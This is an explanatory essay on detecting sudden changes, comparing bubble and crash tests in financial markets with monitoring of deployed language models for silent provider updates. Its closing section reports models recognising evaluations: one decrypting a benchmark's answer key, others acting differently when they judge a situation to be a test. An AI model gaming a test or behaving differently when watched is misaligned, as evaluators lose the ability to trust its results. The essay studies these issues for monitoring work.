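An analyst can also check whether a high score comes from the size of the movements or from their combination by recalculating it with the correlation set to zero. This gives a score of 8 on both days. Dividing the actual scores by 8 gives 0.56 for the day when the assets rose together and 5 for the day when they moved in opposite directions. A ratio above 1 means that the combination made the day more unusual than the sizes alone did.

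In markets, the index tends to jump during recognised crises and stay high for some time. An unusual combination of returns need not coincide with a large movement. On September 26, 2008, American financial shares rose by 3.1 per cent while shares in materials companies fell by 2.5 per cent, although their correlation over the previous ten years was 0.57. The S&P 500 fell by 8.8 per cent on the next trading day, but that day's combination was ordinary because most shares fell together.

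An operator could track a model's daily refusal rate and average answer length. Refusals are usually short, so the average answer is shorter on days with more of them. Suppose the correlation between the two measures is −0.8. A day on which refusals are two standard deviations above average and length is two below scores 4.4, and could simply reflect a different mix of requests. A day on which both are two standard deviations above average scores 40. That might happen if the provider changed the system prompt so that the model explained each refusal at length. Separate charts of the two measures would show equally large movements on both days.

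The index is much worse at detecting small, lasting changes. If an update permanently raised refusals and shortened answers by one standard deviation each, the average daily score would rise only from 2 to 3.1. No single day would stand out, though the average over several weeks might.

The result also depends on which past days the operator uses to calculate the averages and correlations. If the operator keeps recalculating them from recent data, a permanent change becomes part of the baseline and the score falls back, even though the model has not changed back. A fixed baseline avoids this but gradually goes out of date as live traffic changes. The number of correlations to estimate also grows from 1 for two measurements to 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred, so an operator with a few weeks of data can use only a handful of measurements.

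### The Phillips–Shi–Yu test

A bubble is a rise in prices that feeds on itself, as people buy because they expect to sell for more. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, designed a test for the kind of growth this produces. The regression resembles the one for sentiment:

Δ*y*ₜ = *α* + *βy*ₜ₋₁ + *ψ*₁Δ*y*ₜ₋₁ + … + *ε*ₜ.

Here *y* is a price, usually divided by the shares' dividends. In normal times *β* is about zero, so a high price is no more likely to rise than a low one. If *β* is 0.05 and the other terms are zero, a ratio of 100 rises by 5 in the next period and a ratio of 200 rises by 10. The test statistic is the estimate of *β* divided by its standard error, and a large positive value is evidence of explosive growth.

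The choice of data matters, because a long series may contain several bubbles, and an earlier collapse can hide a later boom. The test therefore uses many overlapping windows. For each end date *e*, it computes the statistic for every start date *s* that leaves enough data, and keeps the largest:

*B*(*e*) = the maximum over *s* of the statistic for the window from *s* to *e*.

The rule dates the start of a bubble to the first date when *B*(*e*) exceeds a threshold computed from simulated series without bubbles. The bubble ends on the first date after a minimum duration when *B*(*e*) is below the threshold. Since *B*(*e*) uses no data from after *e*, an analyst can apply the rule as the data comes in.

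In one simulated series of 400 observations with several bubbles, an older version of the test that always starts at the first observation gave 0.71, below even the 10 per cent threshold of 1.19. The version with flexible windows gave 8.59, far above its 1 per cent threshold of 2.71.

Phillips and colleagues then ran the test on the S&P 500's monthly price–dividend ratio from January 1871 to December 2010, using about 1.35 million windows of at least 36 months each. These are the periods after 1900 that the test flagged for at least six months.

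| Episode | Flagged period |
|---|---|
| Banking panic of 1907 | September 1907 – February 1908 |
| Stock market crash of 1917 | August 1917 – April 1918 |
| Great Crash | November 1928 – September 1929 |
| Postwar boom | September 1954 – April 1956 |
| Black Monday | March 1986 – September 1987 |
| Dot-com bubble | July 1995 – August 2001 |
| Subprime mortgage crisis | October 2008 – April 2009 |

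The older version flagged only two periods in the 140 years, one in 1879–80 and one from July 1997 to August 2001. After 1900, CUSUM, which adds up deviations as they arrive, flagged only the Great Crash and the dot-com bubble.

Matching famous events is good evidence that the test responds to something real, but the timing of its alarms varies. It flagged the boom before Black Monday 19 months before the crash and the dot-com boom almost five years before the Nasdaq's peak, so an alarm gives little idea of when prices will fall. In 2008 it raised the alarm only after Lehman had failed. The test can also raise false alarms. If the threshold is set so that each month has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 82 of the 1,645 months tested would exceed the threshold on average even if there had never been a bubble.

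### Why it also flags collapses

The alarm in October 2008 is odd because the test looks for explosive growth, and prices were falling. Phillips and Shi (2019), in *Detecting Financial Collapse and Ballooning Sovereign Risk*, worked out why it happens. Suppose a price stays at 100 for four months and then falls to 95, 90, 85 and 80. The regression compares each change with the price just before it. Most changes from 100 are zero, while every change from a lower price is −5. Lower prices therefore go with falls, so the fitted *β* is positive (0.29), as it would be in a boom.

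This works only if the window includes both the calm and the crash. If it covers the crash alone, every change is −5 whatever the price, and *β* is zero. If the decline slows down, as when a price falls from 100 to 80, 70 and 65, the largest fall comes at the highest price, so *β* is negative. Phillips and Shi prove that as the series gets longer, the test detects steady collapses but has no power against declines that slow down as the price settles at a lower level.

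In their application to the S&P 500 from January 2005 to March 2009, the test's results depended on the series used. With the price alone, it first raised an alarm in September 2008, more than a year after the decline began. With the price–dividend ratio, it also flagged January to March 2008.

Recent crashes are the hardest to detect. Phillips and Shi simulated 50-month series with crashes similar to that of 2007–09. The test correctly detected 74 per cent of the crashes that began after month 30, 49 per cent of those after month 40 and 29 per cent of those after month 45. When it detected a crash that began after month 40, the alarm came five or six months late on average.

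### Is the AI boom a bubble?

Researchers have used these tests on the shares of AI companies, and the results depend heavily on what counts as normal. Basele, Phillips and Shi (2026), in *From Innovation to Speculation*, report clear signs of a bubble in most of the "Magnificent Seven", a group of large American technology companies that includes Nvidia and Microsoft. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, argue that the Phillips–Shi–Yu test can falsely signal a bubble when there is a real technological advance.

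They argue that a major new technology raises dividend growth for some years, after which the effect fades. Investors pay in advance for that growth, and the price rises faster and faster as the best years approach. The price can therefore grow explosively without any speculation. In simulations with such a technology and no bubble, the test should have raised a false alarm in 5 per cent of cases. It raised one in 93 per cent when given prices with their trend removed, and in 100 per cent when given the price–dividend ratio.

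Chen and colleagues propose estimating the part of the price that technology explains, using productivity, investment in information technology and patents, and then testing the rest. For the dot-com years, this adjustment removed an alarm in May 1996 and left one from December 1999 to March 2000. For the rally of 2020–2025, it left none in the Nasdaq as a whole, although Tesla and Apple still showed signs of explosive growth. They acknowledge that the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that there was no bubble. A bubble can lead companies to invest more in technology, so the adjustment may remove part of the bubble.

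Changing volatility can also cause false alarms. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, developed a test that allows for it and found no significant bubble in the Nasdaq between 2020 and 2026. Among twelve AI-related companies, their test flagged six for 2022–2026, including Nvidia and Alphabet, while the older test with a fixed starting point flagged eleven. Sarkar and Wells consider eleven implausible, but nobody knows the true number, so their simulations are better evidence for the new test than the lower count is.

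### Explosive growth in model outputs

A refusal rate is a poor series for the Phillips–Shi–Yu test because it can't exceed 100 per cent and so can't grow explosively for long. The number of tokens an AI agent uses per task would be a better choice. If the agent's mistakes stay in its context and lead to further mistakes, its token use could grow faster the higher it gets. But Chen and colleagues' objection about technology would also apply here. Users who find an agent useful may give it harder and harder tasks, and token use would then accelerate even though the model had not changed. Measuring token use on a fixed set of tasks would rule out this explanation.

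The test would be bad at detecting an overnight swap of one model for another. Suppose daily refusals are 5, 5, 5, 5, 8, 8, 8, 8. The only rise comes when refusals are low, so *β* is −0.25 and the test moves away from an alarm. If the provider instead moved users to the new model in stages and refusals went 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, *β* would be 0.29, the same as in the steady price crash. That signal would fade too once the rollout finished and refusals levelled off.

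## Do markets give warning before a crash?

An alarm from the Phillips–Shi–Yu test gives little information about when a crash will come. Ecologists and climate scientists look for another warning sign, called critical slowing down, in which a system near a tipping point recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. If crashes are tipping points, markets should also recover more slowly as a crash approaches. Most of the evidence from stock markets is against this, although prices often become more variable before a crash.

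### How critical slowing down works

The simplest example has one variable:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *a x*ₜ + noise.

Here *x* is the distance from the system's normal level, and *a*, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that distance left one step later. In three steps, a disturbance of 8 shrinks to 1 if *a* is 0.5, but only to 5.8 if *a* is 0.9. The autocorrelation between neighbouring values equals *a*, so each value resembles the previous one more closely as *a* rises.

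The variance rises too, because old disturbances are still fading when new ones arrive. If the noise has variance *s*², the variance *V* of *x* settles where *V* = *a*²*V* + *s*², which gives *V* = *s*²/(1 − *a*²). The table shows this for *s*² = 1.

| *a* (autocorrelation) | Variance | Steps for half of a disturbance to fade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
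| 0.95 | 10.3 | 13.5 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 69 |

Rising variance alone is not evidence of slowing down. If every shock doubles in size while *a* stays the same, the variance quadruples but the autocorrelation doesn't change.

*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* (Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2016) uses a model that shows why *a* should approach 1 near a tipping point. Without noise, *x* changes at the rate −*h* + 3*x* − *x*³, where *h* is an outside pressure. When *h* is 0, *x* can rest at a high level of 1.73, and small deviations from it fade at a rate of 6. That rate drops to 4.0 when *h* is 1, 1.2 when *h* is 1.9, 0.35 when *h* is 1.99 and zero when *h* is 2. Above 2, the high level no longer exists, and *x* falls to about −2.

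The warning therefore appears only if the pressure *h* rises slowly enough for *x* to settle at each stage and for an analyst to collect enough data while recovery is slowing. If *h* jumped from 0 to 2.5 overnight, *x* would collapse after a period of ordinary behaviour. A large enough shock could also knock *x* out of the high level while *h* was still far below 2. If the analyst measures *x* too rarely, each disturbance fades before the next measurement, which hides the slowing until very late.

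To look for slowing down in real data, researchers usually remove the long-term trend, calculate the autocorrelation in a sliding window, and check whether it rises as the crash approaches. They measure the rise with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of dates in which the later value is higher minus the share in which it is lower. It runs from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise. Neighbouring windows share almost all their data, so the autocorrelation tends to drift smoothly up or down by chance. A standard significance test that ignores this overlap will find far too many trends.

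### Crashes as critical points

The physicist Didier Sornette and colleagues also model crashes as critical points, but they look for the warning in the shape of the price curve. Nayar and Islam (2024), in *Endogenous Crashes as Phase Transitions*, set out the model's main steps. The risk of a crash grows faster and faster towards a critical time *t*_c. Investors will hold the shares only if the price rises quickly enough to make up for that risk, so the price accelerates as well. Until *t*_c, the price *p* follows

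ln *p* = *A* + *B*(*t*_c − *t*)^*m* + *C*(*t*_c − *t*)^*m* cos(*ω* ln(*t*_c − *t*) − *φ*).

When *B* is negative and *m* is between 0 and 1, the first two terms give the accelerating rise. The last term adds waves that become shorter as *t*_c approaches, which is why economists call the model log-periodic. If *ω* is 9.06, for example, each wave is half as long as the one before, so peaks might come 80, 40, 20 and 10 days before *t*_c.

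Unlike a rise in variance, this model gives a date for the crash. But an analyst has to estimate seven numbers from a single price curve, and a formula that flexible can fit many series that have nothing to do with a crash. Nayar and Islam note that some studies have found log-periodic patterns in random noise. They also object that the model assumes the crash instead of deriving it from how people trade. They work for a private firm and propose a rival model, so they are not neutral, but their objections are serious.

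Nayar and Islam also looked for critical slowing down in the share prices of S&P 500 companies from January 2019 to January 2024. They counted any 20 per cent fall in a share's price as a crash and compared trends before crashes with those at other times. Volatility rose slightly before crashes, but autocorrelation showed no trend.

### Stock indices before the major crashes

Guttal and colleagues looked for warning signs in the Dow Jones before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. They also tested the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq before the crashes of 1987, 2000 and 2008, and the main German and British indices before those of 2000 and 2008. In each case they used 1,000 trading days of closing prices ending at the index's peak, which for the Dow came at least a month before the crash. They calculated autocorrelation and variance in sliding windows of 500 days and measured the trend in each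 over the final 250 days.

Guttal and colleagues found little or no upward trend in autocorrelation before any of the crashes. Variance rose strongly before all four crashes in the Dow. It also rose in the other indices, though with weaker statistical support in some cases. They repeated the trend calculation with more than 1.25 million combinations of settings and reached the same conclusions.

They conclude that the shocks hitting the market had gradually grown until one was large enough to cause a crash, even though the market was not near a tipping point. In the one-variable example, this means the noise grows while *a* stays the same. Their analysis cannot show whether the larger shocks came from outside the market or from traders' reactions to one another.

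Guttal and colleagues then searched 115 years of Dow data for equally strong rises in variance, with a τ above 0.9, and found sixteen. Five came before the four major crashes and four before smaller crises, such as the panic of 1907. The other seven were false alarms. This count is generous because it includes a signal that ended in May 1927 as a warning of the 1929 crash, in addition to a later one, and a signal that began in December 1995 as a warning of the dot-com crash. Only seven of the sixteen signals were followed by a crisis within a year of their start.

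The choice of measure also matters. Guttal and colleagues calculated the variance of prices after removing the trend. When they used daily returns instead, the variance did not rise consistently before the 1987 crash in the Nasdaq or the 2000 crash in the Dow and the S&P 500.

In *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018) used shorter periods, of 200 or 500 trading days before each crisis, because they expected any build-up to take months rather than years. Their sliding windows were half as long as each period. They studied share indices, the TED spread (the gap between interest rates on loans between banks and on short-term American government debt) and the VIX (a measure of how volatile investors expect the S&P 500 to be).

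To allow for the overlap between windows, the p-value is calculated from 1,000 artificial price histories. Each history is made of daily returns drawn at random from the historical data, so it has no build-up to a crisis. The p-value is the share of these histories in which autocorrelation rose at least as strongly as it did before the real crisis.

| Series and crisis | τ, 200 days (p-value) | τ, 500 days (p-value) |
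|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, Black Monday 1987 | 0.776 (0.045) | −0.565 (0.838) |
| Hang Seng, Asian crisis 1997 | −0.289 (0.668) | 0.385 (0.251) |
| Nasdaq, dot-com crash 2000 | −0.667 (0.900) | −0.559 (0.825) |
| S&P 500, 2008 | −0.636 (0.866) | −0.557 (0.833) |
| TED spread, 2008 | 0.492 (0.193) | −0.383 (0.702) |
| VIX, 2008 | −0.600 (0.872) | −0.513 (0.825) |

All twelve trends were significant at the 1 per cent level without the correction, although most were downward. Only the rise before Black Monday remained significant after the correction, but in the longer sample the trend before Black Monday was downward. Even that one significant result is weak evidence, because twelve independent tests at the 5 per cent level would produce at least one false positive 46 per cent of the time.

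Diks and colleagues also tested the standard deviation and found no rise significant at the 5 per cent level, though two came close (p = 0.052 and 0.062). Guttal and colleagues used longer windows and partly different crises, so the results do not contradict each other, but they show how much the evidence for rising variability depends on the choice of windows and crises.

A third measure, mutual information, can detect relationships between neighbouring values that autocorrelation misses. It rose significantly in the TED spread before 2008 (p = 0.018). But the first half of that sample contained a short burst of extreme values, which distorted the estimate. After Diks and colleagues adjusted for the changing shape of the distribution, the rise became a slight fall.

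They suggest several reasons why markets might not slow down before a crash. One is that share prices normally behave almost like a random walk, so *a* is already close to 1 and has little room to rise. Another is that traders, unlike the parts of a lake or a climate, react to warnings. If enough of them see a signal and sell, they may bring the crash forward.

### Reports of slowing down and flickering

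Some studies report warnings. Tan and Cheong found slowing down in the American housing market before the 2008 crisis, although Guttal and colleagues say it is unclear whether the result would hold with other settings. *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* (Gatfaoui and de Peretti, 2019) found no rise in variance or autocorrelation before that crisis, but found another possible warning sign, called flickering.

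In ecology, flickering is when a system jumps back and forth between two states before settling in the new one. Gatfaoui and de Peretti looked for something similar in the links between ten European stock markets. In each six-month window, they tested whether one market's returns helped predict another's a day later, and checked for triangles, or sets of three markets that were all linked. Before the 2008 crisis, triangles appeared and disappeared in quick succession. An indicator based on the number of these switches reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.89 about 275 trading days ahead. The AUC is the probability that an indicator is higher at a random time it should flag than at a random time it should not. A useless indicator scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

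The score is less impressive than it looks because the data, which run from 1998 to 2014, contain only three changes of market regime, and only one of these, in July 2007, was the start of a crisis. In a check on data from 2014 to 2018, the indicator missed the first two changes of trend in France and Britain and the first three in Germany. It detected the last two in each country, but these were the end of a decline in February 2016 and the start of a rise that June, so neither detection would have been much use to an investor trying to avoid a crash.

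### Seven Bitcoin cascades

Cryptocurrency markets provide more detailed data than stock indices. Many traders bet on Bitcoin's price with perpetual futures, contracts that have no expiry date and let them take positions much larger than their deposits. If a trader's losses use up too much of the deposit, the exchange closes the position automatically. The forced sale pushes the price down, which can trigger more forced sales. Traders call this a liquidation cascade. The largest on record happened on October 10, 2025, when exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions within a few hours.

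Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Where does the criticality live?*, studied seven such cascades between 2022 and 2025, using one-minute prices and five-minute data on traders' positions and orders. For each cascade, he used 39 combinations of settings to test whether autocorrelation rose over the preceding one to three days. The table gives the percentage of combinations in which autocorrelation rose significantly for the price, open interest (the total value of outstanding contracts) and the ratio of aggressive buying to aggressive selling.

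| Cascade | Price | Open interest | Buy/sell ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022, collapse of the Luna and UST cryptocurrencies | 67 | 38 | no data |
| November 2022, failure of the exchange FTX | 67 | 54 | 26 |
| August 2024, investors unwind trades funded in yen | 72 | 8 | 3 |
| December 2024 | 79 | 26 | 13 |
| February 2025, sudden tariff news | 3 | 10 | 26 |
| April 2025, expected tariff announcement | 85 | 21 | 0 |
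| October 2025, sudden tariff news | 10 | 59 | 74 |

Garcia Seuma tested seven cascades and found no measure that gave a warning every time. In the first he tested, October 2025, autocorrelation rose in open interest and order flow but not in the price, which suggested that the warning lay in traders' borrowing. The pattern was reversed in the second, August 2024, and October 2025 turned out to be the exception among the seven.

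The price showed warning signs before five cascades but not before the two that followed unexpected tariff news. Garcia Seuma suggests there may be two types of cascade. In one, trouble builds over hours or days, which gives the market time to slow down. In the other, a sudden announcement hits a market full of borrowed money, so there is no build-up to detect. The April 2025 cascade fits this idea, because traders knew in advance when that tariff announcement was coming.

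Garcia Seuma bases the idea on seven events and presents it as a hypothesis to test on new ones. If the two failures had fallen at random among the seven events, they would have matched the two sudden shocks one time in 21. But he proposed the two types after seeing the results, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

The five successes are also uncertain, because he did not check how often the price shows the same rise on ordinary days. If ordinary periods had a 50 per cent chance of passing, at least five out of seven would pass 23 per cent of the time. His significance test also appears to ignore the overlap between windows, which made all twelve of Diks and colleagues' trends look significant.

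Price variance rose before essentially all of the cascades, whatever their cause, so it did not help to distinguish them. Garcia Seuma argues that variance often rises in ordinary periods too, because volatile days in these markets tend to cluster.

One signal did pass a test against ordinary periods. The variance of the buy/sell ratio fell before all six cascades for which there was data, as aggressive orders became persistently one-sided. Garcia Seuma compared these falls with the changes before 300 ordinary moments from the same months, leaving out any moment less than 24 hours before a price fall of more than 4 per cent. The variance also fell before about half of the ordinary moments, but usually by less. The fall was more extreme before four of the six cascades than before 95 per cent of the ordinary moments, and was within the normal range before the other two.

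The six together are very unlikely to be a coincidence, but the signal is too weak to warn of an individual cascade. An alarm set at that 95 per cent level would have missed two of the six. It would also go off at 5 per cent of ordinary moments, which is more than once a day with hourly checks.

### Price jumps with and without news

A much larger study supports the idea that some sudden moves build up and others do not. In *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021) examined minute-by-minute prices for 300 New York Stock Exchange shares from 2015 through 2019. They separated exogenous jumps, which follow news from outside the market, from endogenous jumps, which have no apparent outside cause.

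They identified jumps with a score,

*J* = *r*/(*σf*),

where *r* is the return over one minute, *σ* is the share's volatility over roughly the previous trading day, and *f* adjusts for the time of day, since trading is usually busier near the opening and the close. A score above 4.36 in either direction counts as a jump. If *σf* is 0.05 per cent, for example, the price has to move by about 0.22 per cent in a minute. With this threshold, a share with no real jumps would produce a false one on about one day in a hundred.

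The search found 258,671 jumps, which Marcaccioli and colleagues grouped into clusters because one jump often sets off others. They removed clusters that came within 100 minutes of another in the same share, and clusters that coincided with jumps in more than 30 other shares, since these probably reflected economic news. Of the 106,680 clusters that remained, only 1,073 began between one minute before and four minutes after the release of news about the company.

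On average, volatility began to rise up to 75 minutes before endogenous jumps but hardly rose before exogenous ones. It also returned to normal more slowly after endogenous jumps. A self-exciting process, in which every price move temporarily makes further moves more likely, would produce this build-up and slow recovery. Earlier researchers had found similar patterns in views of YouTube videos and sales of books on Amazon.

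The build-up is small, however. On Marcaccioli and colleagues' fitted curve, the average size of *J* was about 0.71 an hour before an endogenous jump, 0.76 ten minutes before and 0.90 one minute before. The increase is clear in an average over 100,000 clusters, but noise would hide it in a single share.

They also tried to tell the two kinds apart without using the news. They fitted a curve to the volatility around each cluster of at least two jumps, then classified the cluster by the curve's asymmetry and its steepness before and after the jump. This worked moderately well, with an AUC of 0.73, or 0.72 on clusters they hadn't used to build the classifier. The method needs data from after the jump, so it couldn't warn anyone beforehand, but it could help an investigator work out whether a sudden change came from inside or outside a system.

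The labels are also less reliable than one would expect from the large numbers. *Riding Wavelets* (Aubrun, Morel and colleagues, 2024), a later study by a group that included two of the same researchers, points out that traders become more active before a scheduled announcement or when news leaks. The resulting jump can then look endogenous even though news caused it. The news database also misses some events. When House Speaker Nancy Pelosi announced an impeachment inquiry into President Trump on September 24, 2019, 248 stocks jumped in the same minute, but a search for news about those companies would not find the cause.

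Aubrun and colleagues sorted 37,452 jumps by the shape of the price movements around them, a method that does not need news labels. About half of the jumps had most of their volatility afterwards, as expected after a surprise, although only 4.3 per cent came within three minutes of recorded news. Part of the difference between these figures arises because they kept jumps that affected many shares at once. Some of these may have started with a jump in one share that traders in other shares treated as news. Another group of jumps had most of their volatility beforehand. These might be endogenous, but traders might instead have been waiting for an announcement that turned out not to matter, so a build-up before a jump does not prove that the cause was internal.

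### Why studying only crashes is misleading

Like Kukacka and Barunik, many researchers who study warning signs start with a list of crashes. This shows how often a signal came before a crash, but an investor needs to know how often a signal is followed by one. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare confusing the two to a mistake in a Californian criminal case. The prosecution argued that a randomly chosen person had less than a one-in-12-million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the lower court took this as proof of guilt. But in a city of millions, several innocent people might match. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968.

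Boettiger and Hastings showed that studying only the cases that crashed can even create a false warning signal. They simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. The birth and death rates stayed the same, so the population never approached a tipping point and could collapse only through an unlucky series of deaths. They took 266 simulations that ended in collapse and calculated the usual warning signs for the period just before it happened.

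Variance and autocorrelation rose more often in the simulated populations that collapsed by chance than in the simulations as a whole. A stable population tends to grow back after it shrinks, so it can collapse by chance only if it falls many times in quick succession. Those falls increase the variance and make neighbouring values similar, which raises autocorrelation, even though the population still recovers from disturbances as quickly as before. Cutting off the data earlier doesn't solve the problem, because in real data nobody knows when the final series of falls began, and an earlier cut could also remove a genuine warning.

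Boettiger and Hastings did better with a more specific test, which fitted an equation for a system approaching a tipping point and gave no false alarms in the 266 runs. They warn that the test could still be biased in other cases, and recommend repeated experiments where possible, because these include the runs that did not collapse.

Even without this bias, the standard warning signs can be weak. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), by the same researchers, reports that a threshold that gives false alarms in 5 per cent of stable systems often catches only 5 per cent of those approaching a transition, which is no better than chance.

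Bertschinger and Pfante (2020), in *Early Warning Signs of Financial Market Turmoils*, tested warning signs on quiet days as well as before turbulent periods. They criticise the studies by Guttal and colleagues and by Diks and colleagues for concentrating on crises, although Guttal and colleagues did count false alarms over 115 years. Bertschinger and Pfante used S&P 500 returns from 1950 to 2016 and an automatic rule to date the start of each turbulent period, which occurred about once every five years. Their indicator of slowing down compares two explanations of recent returns, one in which the variance is constant and one in which it rises as expected near a tipping point.

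The indicator had an AUC of 0.67 one day ahead, 0.63 seven days ahead and 0.53 28 days ahead. A simple measure of recent volatility did better, at 0.70, 0.68 and 0.67. Bertschinger and Pfante considered both somewhat predictive, but only one day ahead. But in simulated markets, some indicators were almost perfect when the simulation used the mechanism they were designed for.

An indicator with an AUC of 0.67 is of little use for predicting such rare events. If its scores are normally distributed with the same spread on ordinary days and on days before turbulence, a threshold that gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of ordinary days would catch about 15 per cent of the turbulent periods. Over 50 years, an investor would get one or two correct warnings and about 630 false ones.

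## How does a model update differ from a shift in trader sentiment?

A provider decides to update a model at a particular time and usually keeps a record of it, whereas traders become pessimistic without anyone deciding when, and no record shows when it happened. An update is therefore even harder to predict from earlier data than a shift in sentiment, but easier to measure afterwards.

### No build-up before an update

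Suppose a provider replaces a model because a cheaper one is ready. The old model's answers contain no information about that decision, so any warning computed from them is as likely before an ordinary day as before an update. If the provider updates on one day in 100 and the warning goes off on 5 per cent of days, it will precede only 5 per cent of updates, and 99 out of 100 warnings will be false.

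The exception is an update made in response to the model's behaviour. Chauvin and colleagues mention providers that modify a model after users find new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safety training. A rise in successful jailbreaks might come before such an update. It would suggest that the provider has a reason to act, but would not show when it will act or what else it will change.

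The record of an update is also of little use to outsiders who cannot see it. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

### One market history, many answers

The crash of October 1987 happened once, and nobody can rerun it. An operator can send a model the same prompt a thousand times before an update and a thousand times after. If the refusal rate changes from *p* to *q*, the number of answers needed on each side is roughly

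*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²,

for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the 5 per cent level. A rise from 5 to 8 per cent takes about 1,100 answers on each side, which an operator could collect in an hour.

The operator has to collect baseline answers while the old model is still running, before there is any reason to suspect a change. If the provider keeps both versions available, the operator can instead query them at the same time, so that nothing else differs between the two samples. This comparison is impossible in markets, because nobody can observe how prices would have moved in September 2008 if Lehman Brothers had survived.

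Repeated answers also have simpler noise than share prices. Price changes have heavy tails, meaning that extreme changes are much more common than in a normal distribution, and volatile days come in clusters. A researcher has to estimate both effects from past data. Refusal counts have neither effect if the answers are independent. With a 5 per cent refusal rate, 100 answers contain five refusals on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2, which the operator can calculate from the rate alone. Answer lengths and token use can still have extreme values.

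The answers are not perfectly independent, however. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, sent one physics problem to a fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025. They scored the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1. The average was 0.632 and showed no trend, but daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20 per cent of the variance in the three-hourly averages. The cycles moved the score by 0.139 between their highest and lowest points. They suggest that providers may save computing power at busy times, for example by sending requests to compressed versions of a model, but they had no data from the servers.

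Collecting more answers at each point would not remove the cycles. If the other 80 per cent of the variance is sampling noise, collecting 100 answers instead of ten would cut that part to a tenth, and the cycles would make up about 71 per cent of the remaining variance. A test that assumes independent answers could then falsely report a change between Monday afternoon and Saturday night. The operator can avoid this by comparing answers from the same hours of the week.

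The size of the problem probably varies between models and tasks. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports fairly stable average results from GPT-4.1 over five days, including a weekend, although responses came faster at the weekend. Five days are too few to show a weekly cycle.

### Partial rollouts and reversals

A provider can give an update to a few users first. The overall output distribution is then a mixture of the old and new ones, so the average moves by only a fraction of the full change. The table shows how many answers an operator needs to detect the change if the update raises refusals from 5 to 8 per cent on only some requests.

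| Share of requests affected | Overall refusal rate after the update | Answers needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | 1,100 |
| 50% | 6.5% | 3,800 |
| 10% | 5.3% | 85,000 |
| 1% | 5.03% | 8.3 million |

The number of answers needed to detect a change grows roughly with the inverse square of the share of requests affected. An operator who can identify the affected requests, say by region or length, should therefore test them separately. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider might switch to lighter models at peak times or serve different versions depending on the query. A monitor that sends only short prompts at night could miss both practices, however many answers it collects.

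A comparison of long periods before and after an update can miss its effect if the update is quickly rolled back. But an operator who knows the dates of the release and the rollback has better evidence about the cause than anyone studying a market crash. If refusals rise at the release and fall at the rollback, coincidence is a much less likely explanation.

### When the users change instead of the model

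In live traffic, the overall refusal rate is

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …,

where each *w* is a category's share of requests and each *r* is the refusal rate in that category. An update changes the *r*'s, while a change in who is asking alters the *w*'s. Either can produce a sharp break in *R*, and a test on *R* alone cannot tell them apart.

The overall refusal rate can rise even as the model becomes more permissive. In the earlier example, 5 per cent of requests were about weapons, and the model refused 40 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest, or 3.9 per cent overall. Suppose a news story raises the share of weapons requests to 15 per cent while an update lowers the refusal rates to 30 per cent for weapons requests and 1 per cent for others. The overall rate rises to 5.35 per cent. An operator who looked only at that number would conclude that the model had become more cautious,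 although it now refuses less in both categories.

The usual remedy is to apply the old shares to the new refusal rates. Here that gives 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 30 = 2.45 per cent, which correctly shows a fall from 3.9 per cent. But this doesn't correct for changes within a category. If the same number of people ask about weapons but their questions become more alarming, the refusal rate in that category rises and the operator may wrongly blame the model.

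An update can also cause users to change their behaviour. People who keep getting refusals may rephrase their questions or go elsewhere, which would bring the overall refusal rate back down even though the model is just as strict. Testing the model with a fixed set of prompts avoids all of these problems, but financial researchers don't have that option.

### Choosing what to measure

A share has one market price, but an operator has to choose what to measure about a model and will miss any change that doesn't affect those measurements. For example, Chauvin and colleagues' method examines only the first token of an answer. At busy times, a provider could shorten answers by raising the probability of the token that ends them, and the method would miss this if the answers still began the same way. Chauvin and colleagues think such changes are rare, because most realistic updates also alter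 the first token's probabilities.

Adding measurements covers more behaviour but creates more chances for a false alarm. With 20 independent measurements, each tested at the 5 per cent level, at least one would raise a false alarm 64 per cent of the time. Testing each at 0.25 per cent lowers that to about 5 per cent, but the operator then needs more data to detect the same change.

### Models that recognise tests

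Unlike traders, a language model does not normally receive warnings about its own behaviour, but it can sometimes detect that a prompt is a test and answer differently. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 in some cases recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted the test's answers.

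Recognition of tests seems to be common. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it examined represented tests and real use differently in at least some of their layers. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model's output stated too often that it was being tested. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantial choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

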